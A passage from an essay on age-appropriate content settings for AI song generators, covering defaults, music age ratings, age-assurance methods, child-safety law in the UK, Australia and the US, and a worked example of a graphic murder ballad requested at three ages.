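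For both comments and Reels, the feature they ranked highest was choosing whether the app removes detected hate speech, blurs it, puts it behind a warning or saves it for later. They also wanted to review and reverse the filter's decisions. For the main feed, their top request was that the filter distinguish hate speech from speech that opposes hate. A filter that hides protest songs from the people those songs defend would not meet that request.

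The group is unusual because most of the activists were on the political left or campaigned for LGBTQIA+ rights, and people who had given up on social media would not have qualified. Instagram also differs from a song generator, because these activists wanted filters to make up for hate speech that the platform had left up. Their answers are a good guide to listening settings, such as a warning before a harsh song starts, but they don't justify letting users weaken the minimum restrictions.

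### Why the default matters so much

*SoK* (2024), a review of research on safe default settings, cites studies in which some or most people never changed the defaults. They may lack time or skill, or they may take the default as a hint about what is reasonable. However, one study found that people often change the settings of their home wireless networks.

Instagram's experience shows that whoever picks the default setting decides what most teenagers will see. In October 2025 it put teenagers in four countries into a "13+" setting inspired by film ratings, and nine in ten have stayed there, according to Meta's *New 13+ Content Settings for Teen Accounts Expanding Globally* (2026). This is weak evidence that they like the setting, because a teenager needs a parent's permission to choose the looser one.

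Meta also asked an outside company, Alice, to test the setting. Alice found 68 per cent less mature content than on a competitor's teen accounts. It also found that Instagram restricted videos of "subway surfing" for teenagers but had no rule for "car surfing". Lists of forbidden subjects go out of date in music as well, and a level defined by how graphic a song is would need less updating.

By default, a song service could reasonably allow swearing and moderate sexual themes in its recommendations to adults, but leave out graphic violence. An adult who asks for a gory verse has consented to it more clearly than they could by changing a setting, so making them find a menu first is a nuisance with no benefit. Settings matter most for songs that a listener hasn't chosen, such as the next track on autoplay.

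### Labels, age ratings and minimum ages

The black-and-white "Parental Advisory" label comes from an agreement that American record companies made in 1985, after a campaign by the Parents Music Resource Center. Zamacola Sánchez de Lamadrid and Garrido-Merchán criticize the label because record companies apply it to their own releases voluntarily, it has no level between explicit and unmarked, and it doesn't show parents whether the problem is sex, violence, drugs or swearing.

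They propose a rating system with five age tiers, modelled on PEGI, the European system that rates video games for ages 3, 7, 12, 16 and 18. A separate language model would score each song for sexual content, violence, drugs and swearing. Expert panels would decide which scores lead to which tier, and human reviewers would check songs that score near a boundary or that users flag. They argue that a rating informs parents without banning anything, and that games rated 18 still sell very well.

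Song generators could adopt this more easily than record companies, since they already check the lyrics and could attach a rating as they make the song. The descriptions would help a parent who tolerates swearing but not gore. However, a five-tier system for every kind of content is a long way off. Zamacola Sánchez de Lamadrid and Garrido-Merchán built a classifier only for sexual content in Spanish, and in one test it agreed with their expert on 59.2 per cent of songs. A rating is also the wrong tool for hate speech, because an "18" on the vermin singalong would still let adults have it and would not help the people it attacks.

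Ratings can limit adults' access to music if shops and services treat them as bans. Germany keeps an official list of media that it considers harmful to minors, including music albums, and restricts their advertising and sale. Artists on such a list lose adult listeners as well as young ones.

Suno describes itself as a "13+ platform". Thirteen is a common minimum age online because an American privacy law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, requires a parent's consent before a service collects personal data from anyone younger. The limit is not based on what a 13-year-old should hear. Suno's rules against graphic violence and sexually explicit content also apply to adults. This makes a separate adult tier less necessary, but it also means that adult songwriters face much the same limits as 13-year-olds.

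An adult-only tier, like the one BandLab uses for strong language, gives adults more freedom but can restrict teenagers too much. BandLab also hides mild songs about sadness, stress and anxiety from younger users, on the grounds that emotions spread easily among them. A 16-year-old's song about a bad winter would then be hidden from the listeners who would understand it best. Showing such songs with a warning and a helpline number would usually be better.

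*Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026) showed 24 parents a dozen realistic exchanges between a child and a chatbot. The parents wanted finer control than a single switch, including the ability to see and adjust individual conversations and controls that change with the child's age. For songs, adjusting controls by age is easy, but letting parents see individual conversations is risky. Lyrics can be private, and a 16-year-old might have good reason not to let a parent read a song about her girlfriend. A parent could set the level for violence without seeing the lyrics.

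### Finding out how old someone is

Every age limit depends on age assurance, which is any method of establishing a user's age or age range. These methods fail in different ways.

| Method | Accuracy | Privacy cost | Lawful users it can shut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing in a birth date | Poor, since anyone can lie | Very low | Almost nobody |
| Prediction from behaviour | Hard for outsiders to check | The service analyses what the user does | Adults with childlike interests |
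| Estimate from a face | Often wrong by several years | A picture of the user's face | Young-looking adults; people without a camera |
| Identity document | High, if the user owns the document | Name, birth date and photograph | People without documents, including many teenagers |
| Credit card | Fairly good for adults, useless for telling 13 from 16 | A link to the user's bank | Adults without a card |
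| Signal from a phone or app store | As good as the check made at set-up | Low for the app, which may learn only an age range | People who share a device or use a web browser |

Age checks based on face estimates need a wide margin. When the American standards agency NIST tested six programs in 2024, the most accurate was off by an average of about three years on visa photographs. If a service's errors also average three years and follow a normal distribution centred on the true age, about 30 per cent of 16-year-olds would pass as 18. If the service required an apparent age of 25, fewer than 1 per cent of 16-year-olds would pass, but about 90 per cent of 20-year-olds would fail and need another check. Telling 13-year-olds from 16-year-olds would also be hard, since about a fifth of 13-year-olds would look 16 or older.

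Identity documents are a more accurate way to check age, but someone has to handle and possibly store them. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said that hackers may have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users through a contractor. A music service that required a passport before generating a song about a drowning would take the same risk while giving minors very little protection.

Instagram predicts ages and applies its teen protections to suspected teenagers even if they claim to be adults, according to Meta's *Instagram Teen Accounts Will Be Inspired by 13+ Movie Ratings Criteria* (2025). Age prediction would work badly on a song generator because adults also make songs for children. A nursery teacher who makes forty songs about ducks, for example, would appear to be a young child. Anyone the system wrongly treats as a child needs a quick way to correct the error, preferably with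 a choice of methods.

For fictional violence, a declared age combined with a signal from the phone is probably enough. A stronger check makes sense for songs that are close to pornography, and in some countries the law may require one.

### The law on children in December 2026

The UK's Online Safety Act explicitly covers music. Since July 2025, its child-safety duties have applied to regulated services that children are likely to use, which may include a song generator with a public gallery. Its strictest duty applies to pornography and to content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. A service that allows such content must keep children away from it with "highly effective" age assurance, which requires more than asking users to type in their birth date.

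A lighter duty covers bullying, abuse based on characteristics such as race or religion, encouragement of serious violence, and realistic depictions of it. A service must protect children in the age groups at risk from this content, so it can treat a 13-year-old and a 16-year-old differently. It is unclear whether a ballad that only describes a drowning in words counts as a realistic depiction. A cautious company could label the most graphic songs and keep them out of younger children's recommendations, without requiring identity checks for all folk music.

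Ofcom found no significant change in the share of children who encountered harmful content during the first nine months of the duties, according to EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026). In the Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026), a transcript of evidence to the House of Lords, the chair asked witnesses whether the Act could still achieve its aims. Nine months is a short time, and the finding covers online services in general, but it gives some reason to doubt that a legal duty alone protects children.

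On 16 November 2026, the minister Ian Murray laid amendments to four of Ofcom's codes, and one new code, before Parliament. Murray (2026) explains in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* that they mainly concern illegal content and include a measure to remove it from the feeds that services recommend to children. A violent ballad is lawful, so this measure should not affect it. Children's use of AI is likely to keep the subject under discussion. Eight in ten UK children now use AI chatbots, compared with two thirds of adults, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026).

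Australia's Age-Restricted Material Codes cover material including pornography, high-impact violence and content about self-harm. Industry groups wrote the codes, and the eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator, registered them. The last set of codes took effect in March 2026 and applies to app stores, social media and some AI services. Services with a high risk of providing such material must check that a user is an adult. The categories come from film and game classification, so applying them to lyrics takes some guesswork. Australia has also barred under-16s from having accounts on major social media platforms since December 2025. A song service where users follow and message each other should find out whether that ban covers it.

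The US Constitution gives states less room to restrict minors' access to violent material than to sexual material. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that America had no tradition of keeping depictions of violence from children, and pointed to the gore in Grimms' fairy tales. California relied on research by Craig Anderson, who also ran the best-known experiments on violent songs, but the court found that his studies did not prove that games make minors act aggressively. A state law against selling murder ballads to teenagers would very probably fail for the same reasons.

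The Supreme Court treats sexual content differently. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), it upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the six-justice majority that adults have no right to avoid such a check, because the state may keep this material from children and the burden on adults is incidental. Justice Elena Kagan dissented, arguing for a stricter test because adults have a right to the material and an age check can deter them. An ordinary song generator falls well below the one-third limit, but a site devoted to pornographic songs might exceed it.

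Utah, Texas and Louisiana passed laws in 2025 to move age checks to the app store, with their main duties due to start in 2026. The laws require stores to establish users' ages, obtain a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app, and pass the user's age range to the developer. A federal judge blocked the Texas law on free speech grounds in December 2025, a few days before it was due to start, and Texas appealed. A company should check which of these laws are in force before it relies on age ranges from app stores.

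California's law, scheduled to start on 1 January 2027, requires less of users. Phones and computers will have to ask for an age at set-up and send apps one of four ranges: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. The law doesn't require documents, so a child can still lie, but a song service would get the ranges it needs without learning anyone's birthday.

### One ballad and three ages

Suppose a user asks for the ballad about the prisoner who drowned his sweetheart, with a verse that describes her body in detail after a week in the river. The sweetheart is invented, so the song does not breach the fixed floor, and only the graphic violence setting matters. Instagram originally let parents decide whether teenagers under 16 could loosen their settings, according to Meta's *Introducing Instagram Teen Accounts* (2024), and the same arrangement works for this setting.

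| Who asks | For private use | For publication |
|---|---|---|
| A 13-year-old | Make the ballad without the verse about the body, unless a parent has allowed graphic violence | Publish the version without that verse, open to everyone, from a profile that is private by default |
| A 16-year-old | Make the whole ballad after a short warning | Publish the whole ballad with a "graphic violence" label, for listeners aged 16 and over |
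| An adult | Make the whole ballad | Publish the whole ballad with the same label, hidden from under-16s and from anyone who has turned graphic violence off |

The 13-year-old's limit is the most debatable. The evidence that a gory verse harms anyone is weak, and many 13-year-olds have read more graphic material in a school library. The limit rests mainly on what parents expect, and it is acceptable because it removes only one verse and a parent can lift it. Blocking the whole ballad would go too far. The 16-year-old needs no permission, since asking for the verse is a choice, and the label protects listeners who didn't ask. In the UK or Australia, a company may have to apply a stricter limit to the published version if a regulator decides the verse counts as graphic violence.

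If the user gives the sweetheart a living woman's name and street, the service should refuse in all six cases. A parent's permission makes no difference, because the parent can't consent for her either.
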